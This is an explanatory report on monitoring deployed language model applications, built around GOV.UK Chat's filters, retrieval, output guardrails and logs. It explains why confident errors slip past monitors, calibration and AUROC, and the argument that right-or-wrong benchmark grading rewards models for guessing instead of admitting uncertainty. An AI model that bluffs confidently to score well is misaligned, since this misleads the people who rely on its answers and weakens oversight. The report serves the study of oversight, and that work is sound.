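# Quality checks, filters and logs for deployed language model applications: what monitoring catches and what it misses

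## How a language model application is built and watched

A language model is a computer program that generates text one fragment at a time, using patterns from the very large body of writing it was trained on. A language model application is a product built around such a model, with its own instructions, source documents, filters and interface. Organisations that release one to the public usually promise to check its accuracy, filter its output and log its conversations so that they can improve it. Monitoring is any measurement of the application once it is in use. Confident errors, which are wrong answers that are on topic, fluent and free of any sign of doubt, are hard to catch with any of these methods.

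GOV.UK Chat, the British government's public assistant, is a good running example because its operators have published its design, its tests and much of their developer documentation. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype in July 2023 and later invited 1,000 people to try a version based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) reported that the answers were not accurate enough for the site. A few contained invented information, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate questions.

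Two public pilots followed. The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* announced the first in November 2024. That pilot used GPT-4o and began on selected business pages of the website. The second ran inside the GOV.UK phone app in 2025 and used Anthropic's Claude models. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 10,136 people asked the web version 23,838 questions, and 641 people asked the app version 2,670 questions in four weeks. It also reports accuracy of 90 per cent, up from 76 per cent at the earliest benchmark.

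GDS opened the tool to all users of the app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, to watch it in real conditions, and launched it officially on 14 May. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports that by then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. Those people were a small part of the potential audience. *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (Trendall, 2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users at launch, each of whom has to opt in to Chat.

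### One question, step by step

The launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, lists questions the tool should handle, including "I've just had a baby. How can the government help me?" *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the steps such a question went through in the October 2025 app pilot. Individual models may have changed since.

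Before any language model is involved, the application checks the question for fixed character patterns that indicate phone numbers, email addresses or payment card numbers. If it finds a match, it rejects the question and tells the user why. The check looks only for these patterns, so it misses names and medical histories written in ordinary words. If the question passes, the application saves it to a database as the start of the stored record of the conversation.

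The next two steps deal with the user's intent. One is a filter for jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the system into harmful or inappropriate output. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a page of the developers' documentation, describes it as a separate call to a language model that returns pass or fail. The other is the question router. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), by the Government Digital Service (GDS), explains that the model picks one response strategy from a predefined set. The application answers a greeting with a greeting, directs a request for advice to somewhere more suitable, and passes a genuine question on to the search. After the web pilot, GDS also let the application ask the user a clarifying question. Both steps run before the application writes an answer, so neither can catch a wrong one.

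The design is called retrieval-augmented generation because the application first retrieves relevant documents and the model then answers from them. GDS doesn't train the model. It keeps a search index, which in October 2025 held about 100,000 of the more than 700,000 pages on GOV.UK, after a filter had removed the types of page likely to contain personal data or otherwise unsuitable for a chatbot. *Message Queue consumption*, another documentation page, describes how the index is updated. Whenever a department publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends a message, and the application splits the page into chunks at its headings and updates the chunks that differ from those it already holds. If the department has withdrawn the page, the application deletes that page's chunks.

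A second model, Amazon's Titan, turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The new parent's question gets an embedding too, and the search returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest to it. A page on Child Benefit can therefore turn up even if it shares few words with the question. A further step re-orders the results to favour more current and relevant types of document.

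Closeness of meaning is a useful but imperfect guide to relevance. A chunk written for self-employed parents may match the question as closely as the chunk that applies to the person asking, and a rule may appear under one heading and its exception under the next. The search also depends on what departments have written. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) warned them that the tool "can only be as good as the content published on GOV.UK".

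Claude then receives the question, the selected chunks with their headings, and an instruction to base the answer only on GOV.UK guidance. If the guidance covers only part of the question, Claude should give a partial answer. The instruction makes Claude less likely to invent information but doesn't rule it out, because the model can still draw on what it learned in training. A reader of the Government Digital Service post asked how the first version kept to GOV.UK content, and the lead data scientist, Matthew Gregory, replied that prompting had made it rely "mainly" on the retrieved pages.

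The finished answer goes through an output filter before the user receives it. *Output guardrails* (2024), the developers' record of the decision to add this filter, explains that colleagues who tried to break the system had produced problem answers that GDS did not think better instructions could prevent. The filter is another model call that checks the answer against a numbered list of rules on matters such as personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric. It returns either a clean result or the numbers of the rules that the answer broke. DSIT adds tone and quality to the list. This is the first safeguard that checks the answer itself, but a polite, neutral answer that gives the wrong number of weeks of maternity pay can still pass the rules on personal data, politics and tone.

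The answer appears on the phone with links to the pages behind it, so the user can compare the two, but may not. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that in research for the web pilot, some people thought an answer could not be wrong because it came from GOV.UK, and others thought they would notice if it were. When researchers asked participants about this after the designers had reworked the opening messages, just under 80 per cent understood that the tool can give inaccurate information.

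The last safeguard is the interaction log. The database keeps the question, the answer and the details of each model response for 12 months, and the Chat team can read them through an administration screen or analyse them in bulk. Because the log holds the whole exchange, it provides more information than any other safeguard has available. It is also the slowest safeguard, since the parent has already received the answer, and may have acted on it, by the time anyone reads the entry.

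### Why a wrong answer raises no alarm

Engineers usually monitor software by its uptime, speed and error codes, which show whether a server handled a request. They monitor GOV.UK Chat the same way. According to *Support GOV.UK Chat*, the application follows the same support process as other GOV.UK applications, and the phone app connects to it over the ordinary web protocol.

Suppose the model gives the new parent the wrong deadline for a claim. The server is up, the answer took about 10.7 seconds (the pilot average), and the server returns a success code because the reply contains well-formed text. All three measurements are accurate, but none of them shows whether the deadline is right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "silent failures" for such faults, in which a system stays available and returns technically valid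 responses while their quality gets worse.

A reported error can also lead to faults that go unreported. If the indexing program meets an unanticipated error while processing a changed page, it discards the message and does not retry, because a person will have to fix the code. The developers get an error report, but until someone acts on it, the index may keep the outdated text, and every answer drawn from that text counts as a success.

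### Marking answers, and marking the checks

To identify errors, checkers need a correct answer to compare with the model's output. This answer, established independently of the model, is called ground truth. For the question about the new baby, a content designer might write it from the guidance without looking at the model's reply. GDS has used such example answers, and subject experts at the tax authority, HMRC, have scored the tool's output.

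Monitoring after release lacks the ground truth available in testing before release. GDS's testing tool, *govuk-chat-evaluation*, typically starts from a dataset that pairs each input with an expected output. It runs each input through the application and compares the result with the expected output. This can expose a fluent but wrong answer if the dataset contains a question that triggers it. After release, the questions come from the public, without expected outputs.

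Good test results before release do not guarantee that an application will work well in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), gives two reasons: a model can respond differently to identical input, and a controlled test leaves out most of the variety of real use. GDS therefore runs automated tests, has experts read its logs, and uses an automatic live monitor that flags possible problems for people to review.

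An automatic check on live answers has to use a substitute for ground truth, some feature of an answer that tends to accompany errors. It can miss a faulty answer or raise a false alarm by flagging a sound one. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and a check flags 12, six of them wrong and six right, it has made four misses and six false alarms. It caught 60 per cent of the errors and flagged fewer than 7 per cent of the sound answers, but half of its flags are mistaken because sound answers are so much more common.

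A stricter check misses less but raises more false alarms. In the decision record for its output filter, GDS called for particular attention to false alarms, which would restrict what the tool could do for people, and judged misses tolerable in a closed pilot. The case for tolerating misses is much weaker for a service open to every user of the app.

Many checks produce a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, and researchers often summarise the score's quality as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If every wrong answer is paired with every right one, the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score, with ties counted as half. For example, if two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones and the wrong answer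 at 0.4 scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

A check can have a high AUROC and still miss an entire group of wrong answers, because AUROC is an average over all the wrong answers. If nine out of ten wrong answers score above every right answer and the tenth scores below every right answer, the AUROC is 0.9. Any threshold low enough to catch the tenth would also flag every other answer.

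### What organisations do in practice

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation set out to collect what practitioners know about monitoring. Its staff began with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories, then held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They expanded the literature to 87 papers by following citations and attendees' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers the same way. The team identified six kinds of monitoring through this process.

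| Category | What it measures | A question it would raise for GOV.UK Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended | Are answers on childcare still right after the rules change? |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | How long does an answer take? |
| Human factors | Whether people get transparent, high-quality output | Do users open the source links? |
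| Security | Where attack or misuse could succeed | Does any jailbreak get through? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and guidelines | Does the database delete conversations after 12 months? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects downstream, including on human flourishing | Do more people claim the support they are owed? |

A confident error belongs under functionality but could equally go under human factors, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. On functionality, the experts worried more about how to measure it than what to measure. The report's main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still at an early stage. Participants described a lack of trusted standards, and some asked how to combine human marking with a model judge (a language model that marks a language model's answers) when there are too many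 answers for the available staff to mark. The report draws on expert testimony and a reading of the literature, and it does not measure how well existing methods perform.

The November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues is closer to daily practice. It covers 94 sources on systems in live use, 57 of them from outside the academic literature. Since 39 are the websites of monitoring tools, the review partly describes products for sale. It divides monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Software does most of the observing, detecting and notifying, while people still do much of the work of choosing baselines and thresholds, diagnosing problems and fixing them.

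None of the 94 sources covers a whole production system, which makes faults hard to trace. In retrieval-augmented generation, a low score for the final answer doesn't show whether the search missed the right page or the model misread it, so a team has to measure the search and the model's reading separately.

The evidence that monitoring works is thin. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled evaluations, and nine report evaluations in live production. Most of the evidence on generative AI, which includes language models, comes from vendors and other non-academic sources. An organisation that buys one of these tools will probably have to count the misses and false alarms on its own users' questions itself, and pay someone to establish the ground truth.

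## What a confident error is and why models make them

A confident error is a model's answer that is wrong or materially misleading and contains no hedge, warning or request for more detail. An answer in which every sentence is true is still materially misleading if it would lead the reader to do the wrong thing. For example, it might describe a benefit accurately but leave out the rule that excludes the person who asked. A standing notice that the tool can make mistakes doesn't count as a warning, because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike.

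Researchers write more often about hallucinations than about confident errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. The two categories only partly overlap, because a model can hedge a hallucination, and some definitions of hallucination exclude confident errors that a model copies faithfully from an out-of-date page.

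### Three meanings of "confident"

"Confident" can refer to the tone of an answer, the level of confidence the model states, or the probability it assigns internally to its words.

Most users can judge an answer only by its tone. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarise a paper and being told that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27 per cent. The paper reports on poetry workshops with two community groups. It does not study memory and contains no such figure. The summary sounded as assured as an abstract, and Illingworth caught the error only because it was Illingworth's own paper.

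A developer can ask a model to state its confidence as a figure, such as "90 per cent sure". The model generates that figure in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that answers marked "90 per cent" are right nine times out of ten.

At each step in writing a response, a model calculates a probability for every fragment of text that could come next, then usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Developers can read these internal probabilities in some systems, but users don't see them. The probabilities measure how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. For example, "1 July" and "the first of July" are the same answer, but its probability is split between the two wordings.

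A model can sound certain of an answer to which it assigns a low probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Each reply was a bare date that sounded as certain as a correct answer would, yet the variation suggests that no single date had a high probability. A monitor that searched for hedging words would have passed all three answers, while one that repeated the question would have found that they disagreed. A model can also add "you may wish to check this" to an answer that has nearly all the probability.

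### Five kinds of error and the traces they leave

Which?, a British consumer organisation, has asked popular chatbots everyday money questions, and its press release adds examples about travel. TechRound, a technology news site, describes a question about ISAs (tax-free savings accounts) that contained a deliberate mistake. The models behind these chatbots have since changed, so the examples illustrate kinds of error but provide little evidence of current error rates.

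| Kind of error | Example | Visible trace in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | ChatGPT named a savings product that did not exist (Which?) | Usually none. A missing or dead link may expose it. |
| Acceptance of a false premise | The question assumed an ISA allowance of £25,000. The limit was £20,000, and neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected it (TechRound) | The false figure is in the question, but the person who typed it believes it. |
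| Outdated fact | ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which had closed (Which?) | Sometimes an old date on the linked page. |
| Omitted exception | Copilot said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund for a cancelled or delayed flight (Which?) | At most an absolute word such as "always". |
| Right rule applied to the wrong case | ChatGPT said that travel insurance is mandatory for visits to Schengen states. The rule covers people travelling on a visa, which UK residents do not need (Which?) | None. The rule exists and a source would confirm it. |

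Comparing an answer with reliable sources may catch an invented product, because the product should be missing from them. The error in the insurance answer is harder to catch because the missing fact is about the user. If someone asks GOV.UK Chat about a benefit without mentioning that they live in Scotland, there may be nothing in the answer or the source page to show that the English rule is the wrong one.

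### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual share of correct answers. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on about 70 per cent of those days. Researchers apply the same test to a model's internal probabilities.

Expected calibration error puts a number on the mismatch. The tester sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model gives ten answers:

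| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 30 points |
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error is (5/10 × 0.30) + (5/10 × 0.10) = 0.20, where 0 is perfect calibration. The model's average confidence (70 per cent) and overall accuracy (60 per cent) differ by only 10 points, because its underconfidence at 50 per cent partly offsets its overconfidence at 90 per cent.

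The two wrong answers at 90 per cent are confident errors as defined above. Better calibration would make them rarer but wouldn't remove them, because even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives at 90 per cent. Confidence scores can also be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. If the model had attached 60 per cent to all ten answers, its calibration error would be 0, but an operator couldn't use the scores to tell the six right answers from the four wrong ones. The model's AUROC would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

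### Why training makes some errors likely

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, explain hallucinations in two parts, one for each stage of training. The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model by fitting it to a very large body of text. The second, post-training, turns the base model into a useful assistant.

Their first premise is that every statement in the training text is true. Real text contains mistakes, which should only raise the error rate, so any rate that follows from this premise is a minimum.

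The next premise is that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. To prove it, they turn the model into a classifier that answers "Is this statement valid?" Let E be the number of plausible false statements and V the number of valid ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The test set is half true statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half false statements picked at random. Call the share of false statements that the classifier accepts *a*, and the share of true statements that it rejects *b*. Its overall error rate is then (a + b)/2. The proof adds up the probability that the model will generate something false:

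- The classifier accepts a × E false statements. Each has a probability above 1/E, so together they have a probability of at least *a*.
- The rejected true statements make up a share *b* of the training text. A calibrated model gives the whole set of rejected statements about the same total probability, *b*. Valid statements can account for at most V/E of that, since there are at most V of them with at most 1/E each. False statements take up the rest.

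Adding the two gives the theorem:

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × error rate in classification − V/E − δ

Here δ is the model's miscalibration at the 1/E threshold. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. This is because if the model could fit the text better just by raising or lowering the probability of all the accepted statements together, further training would make that change.

The third premise is that some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For a birthday that never appeared in training, the classifier can only guess, so its error rate is one half. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so V/E is tiny, and the theorem puts the model's error rate on these birthdays close to 100 per cent.

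The paper estimates how often this happens with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Famous people's birthdays appear many times, and large models seldom miss them. By the same reasoning, a model working from memory should do better on the state pension age than on an exception to a little-used allowance, which is one reason for GOV.UK Chat to fetch the relevant page before answering.

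Missing facts are only one cause of confident errors. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", because it processes text in multi-letter fragments and handles spelling poorly. DeepSeek-R1, which works through a problem in writing before answering, spelled the word out and counted one. Models also repeat falsehoods in their training text and make errors on questions unlike any in that text.

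### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to write "I don't know" instead of inventing a birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's tests discourage this, because most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess scores *p* points on average and an abstention scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy however small *p* is. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and developers who select for high scores will choose the guesser. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer with an invented detail.

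Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The tester chooses a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering scores better than abstaining when this is above 0. Multiplying through by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > t(1 − p), which simplifies to p > t. With a threshold of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so a model that is 80 per cent likely to be right would average 0.8 − (0.2 × 9) = −1 by answering and should abstain. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 3 points at 0.75, although the paper prints 2 for the latter.

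Several standardised exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties, as have some specialist hallucination tests. Kalai and colleagues want them added to the mainstream benchmarks that developers compete on, since a few extra tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

### Objections to the explanation

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, although some critics conclude from results like the theorem that it is. A program that used a fixed database of questions and a calculator, and answered "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The theorem applies to models that match the statistics of their training text, and post-training can move a model away from those statistics.

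Retrieval reduces hallucinations by letting an application look up answers instead of relying on the model's memory, but it doesn't eliminate them. When a search returns nothing useful, a model whose training rewarded guessing may still guess. Retrieval also does little to prevent miscounting and similar errors.

The argument's treatment of truth is a more technical difficulty. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, examines the argument's predecessor, a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala. That framework covers only text generated without a question, and it counts a statement as a fact if the training source could contain it. A model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true. The 2025 version adds questions and separates valid answers from errors, but it classifies each answer using only the question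 and the reply. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a person who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their definition of error doesn't cover this, and it would also miss many cases where a model applies the right rule to the wrong person.

The second half of the argument has weaker support than the first. The paper proves that right-or-wrong grading makes guessing the best policy and finds that such grading is common, but it doesn't train the same model under two grading schemes to measure how much of the problem a change in grading would remove. The remedy also depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, because a model that is 95 per cent confident in a wrong answer will still give it when the threshold is 90 per cent.

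### Wrong with high certainty

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that models can answer correctly. They put trivia questions to open models from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families and kept those that a model consistently got right over six attempts. They then asked the same questions in a different setting. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are preparing for a test, and the text contains small mistakes. Because the model had already answered these questions correctly, missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation for a wrong answer in the new setting.

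The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first fragment, by the gap between that probability and the next most likely fragment's, and by semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of the answers varies when the model is asked the same question repeatedly. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 per cent of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

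Post-training seemed to make this worse. About 20 per cent of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or more. In the version tuned to follow instructions, which is closer to what a public application uses, about 20 per cent had a probability of 0.9 or more. On one set of questions, the tuned model's high-probability errors in the two settings overlapped by 36 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for random selections of its errors, so they weren't just random noise.

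These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers, and the experiment used settings meant to provoke mistakes. The models were small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The experiment shows that errors of this kind exist and recur, but it does not measure how often a current application makes them.

*Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) instead studied stated confidence, using 532 yes-or-no factual questions in 11 subject areas. When OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini had to answer every question, it got 63.9 per cent right. It answered 21.1 per cent of the questions wrongly while stating a confidence of at least 80 per cent, so about 58 per cent of its errors were confident ones.

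When told to decline questions too vague to answer responsibly, the model answered 42.7 per cent of all questions. Confident errors fell to 2.8 per cent of the total, but right answers also fell, from 63.9 to 31.8 per cent. Few people would keep using an adviser who declined more than half their questions. Telling the model to check its own reasoning first gave results in between, with 57.1 per cent of questions answered, 6.4 per cent confidently wrong and 38.5 per cent right.

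Okutomi also tested the common idea that confident errors are fragile, so that a slight disturbance would expose them. Okutomi took 40 questions that gpt-4.1-mini had confidently answered correctly and 40 that it had confidently answered wrongly, ran them through three open models, added small random changes to the numbers that represent the input, and measured how far each model's internal state moved. The two sets differed by at most 0.13 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero. This fits what Okutomi calls stable miscalibration, in which a model settles firmly on a wrong answer. The evidence is indirect, because the labels came from one model and the measurements from others, and Okutomi compiled the questions without independent markers. If the finding holds, checks that look for instability will detect little in such cases, least of all in self-consistent errors, where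 the model gives a wrong answer with the same meaning every time.

### Error rates in 2026

The newest models get far more hard factual questions right. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience, whose main index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This amounts to Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 0.5. When the test launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). By about September 2026, the top score was 44, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the latest leaderboard, it is 67, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

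Fable 5.2 answered 79 per cent of the questions correctly, so its index of 67 implies that it answered about 12 per cent wrongly. The same subtraction gives about 24 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which answered 67 per cent correctly and had an index of 43. The share of wrong answers halved between the two versions, while the share of questions that the model declined or only partly answered stayed at about 9 per cent. This suggests that the gain came from answering more questions correctly rather than from declining more of them. Fable 5.2 still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

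Artificial Analysis publishes a separate hallucination rate, which counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model failed to get right. The lowest on the September board was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can get a low rate by declining almost everything it can't answer, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI's own measure fell from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent with GPT-6 Astra.

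Results on news and public affairs are more mixed. Forum AI, which evaluates chatbots, put more than 3,100 questions to four of them. Nearly 36 per cent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* found at least one false claim in 25 per cent of Gemini's answers, 41 per cent of Claude's and 43 per cent of Grok's. Many of the errors were small and precise, such as a share price wrong by a few dollars or a market date wrong by a day. Claude had the best average score for source quality, so good sources did not guarantee accurate answers.

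*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a better result. In a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors over five months of asking chatbots about claims it was about to check. In one case, a Gemini model correctly said there were no reports of Prince William challenging the mayor of London, but falsely added that the King had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Google objected that the charity had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reproduce the ordinary ChatGPT experience. Full Fact did not give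 the total number of answers, so an error rate can't be calculated.

The charity Full Fact then ran a more systematic benchmark, published in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, or about 1,540 answers per chatbot if they missed no days. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

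Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehoods about the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots repeatedly made subtler errors. They presented old figures and policies as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Asking every day also revealed changes that a single test would have missed. For example, one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

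## Measuring how often a deployed application is wrong

Full Fact's staff could mark every answer by hand because they had only 22 questions. A public service receives thousands of new questions, so its staff have to draw a random sample of conversations from the log. They establish the ground truth for each question and mark the answers against it. The share they mark wrong estimates the error rate across all conversations. The work is slow, but it is the most direct way to count confident errors, because staff check whether each answer is right regardless of how sure it sounds.

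### What counts as wrong

The result depends on what the markers look for. The Government Digital Service judges GOV.UK Chat by six criteria:

| Criterion | What GDS looks for | How an answer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | It gives the wrong deadline |
| Factual completeness | All necessary details | It gives the deadline but omits an exception |
| Relevance and answer rate | A response to the question asked, and correct handling of questions outside the tool's scope | It describes a different benefit, or declines a question that the guidance covers |
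| Groundedness | Strict use of the retrieved pages | It adds a detail from the model's training |
| Reliability | Consistent performance and answers | It gives two people different deadlines |
| Reputational safety | Low risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content | It takes a side in party politics |

An answer can pass a check of its stated facts but fail a check for completeness. When Which? asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rent, the tool correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting limits and the deadline for new landlords to register. It didn't mention that a landlord must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses, or that mortgage interest is not a simple deductible expense. A marker who checked for completeness would probably fail this answer because of those omissions.

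The answer rate matters because an accuracy score based only on the answers given leaves out refusals. The Which? writer, for example, asked several times how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and never got an answer.

### GOV.UK Chat's 90 per cent

GDS reports that accuracy across all topics rose from 76 to 90 per cent, based on assessments by subject experts and automated tools. In its public record of the system, GDS says it uses model judges to compare versions during development and structured manual marking to estimate performance for colleagues and stakeholders. The 90 per cent figure is therefore probably based mostly on human marking, but GDS gives no breakdown.

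Government Digital Service assessors rated an answer accurate only if it met all the standards for content published on GOV.UK. Answers that failed often covered only part of the question. The score therefore combines accuracy with completeness, and some of the remaining 10 per cent of answers were incomplete rather than false.

GOV.UK Chat answered 88 per cent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 per cent accuracy figure refers only to the answers it gave, then about 79 of every 100 such questions got an accurate answer, 9 got an inaccurate one and 12 got none.

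The largest omission from these results is how serious the errors are. At 90 per cent accuracy, about 100 of every 1,000 answers are inaccurate. The score would be the same whether all 100 left out a minor detail or 20 of them led someone to miss a payment. GDS could fix this by having its markers grade the harm each inaccurate answer might do. GDS also gives no breakdown by topic, so a user can't tell whether answers about tax are as accurate as answers about driving licences.

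Outside tests suggest that tax is harder. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for the public, asked the tool common tax questions. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports accuracy below 90 per cent, without giving an exact figure, and LITRG cautions that its sample was much smaller than GDS's. When asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the tool answered no. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the tax bill could be large.

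Another answer was partly right. A person with a pension of £33,000 asked about repaying a heating payment, and the tool's answer began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." That is true only if the person's total taxable income stays below £35,000. The answer later suggested checking the threshold, but a reader who stopped after the first line would have missed the condition. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) reports similar complaints from the tax expert Dan Neidle about childcare thresholds and capital gains tax.

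The testers may also have used a different ground truth. GDS checks facts against GOV.UK, while a tax specialist compares an answer with tax law. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) notes that the tool draws on general guidance, not HMRC's detailed manuals. If the general guidance simplifies a rule, an answer faithful to it could pass GDS's check and still mislead someone to whom the full rule applies.

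The rise from 76 to 90 per cent shows that the service improved, but not why, because the Government Digital Service (GDS) changed the model, the search and the instructions between the two measurements, and the people asking the questions changed too. When GDS launched the tool in May 2026, it reported "the same level of performance" as in the pilot but gave no new figure.

### How many answers to read

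A sample gives an estimate with a margin of error, since another random sample would contain a slightly different share of wrong answers. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* answers, the usual 95 per cent margin is:

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p)/n)

In the app pilot, GDS reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within the tool's scope. With *p* at 0.9, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.09/1,338), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the true figure for similar questions would probably lie between 88.4 and 91.6 per cent. If 100 of those questions were about one topic, the margin for that topic would be about 6 points. Halving either margin would take four times as many answers.

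The formula assumes that the answers are independent and the marking is right. Each pilot user asked roughly four questions, which may resemble one another, so the real margin is probably somewhat wider. The users were also testers with iPhones, and a larger sample of the same people would not show how the tool performs for everyone else.

The number of answers a service gives hardly affects the margin of error, so an operator doesn't have to read them all. The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) runs a virtual assistant called Charlie, which it now describes as a generative AI tool. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa's $18 Million CRA Chatbot 'Charlie'* (2025) reports that accuracy was about 90 per cent in tests before the generative version's release. The agency said it could not confirm accuracy in real use without reviewing every interaction. But a random sample of about 1,300 answers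 would give the CRA a margin of less than 2 points, even if Charlie answered millions of questions.

An operator can learn little from a very small sample. Canada's Auditor General asked the earlier, scripted version of Charlie six questions, and it answered two correctly. Other public AI tools got five of the six right, according to a committee transcript on openparliament.ca. Even if the six questions had been a random sample, two correct answers would be consistent with a true accuracy from about 4 to 78 per cent.

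A sample with no errors doesn't show that an application makes none. If 1 per cent of answers are wrong, the chance that 300 random answers are all right is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. So a team that finds no errors in 300 answers can't confidently rule out an error rate near 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, when a sample has no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 3 divided by the number of answers read. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a test of assistants on questions about European AI law, a human reviewer agreed with a model judge in all 50 sampled cases. By the same rule, the two might still disagree in up to 6 per cent of all cases.

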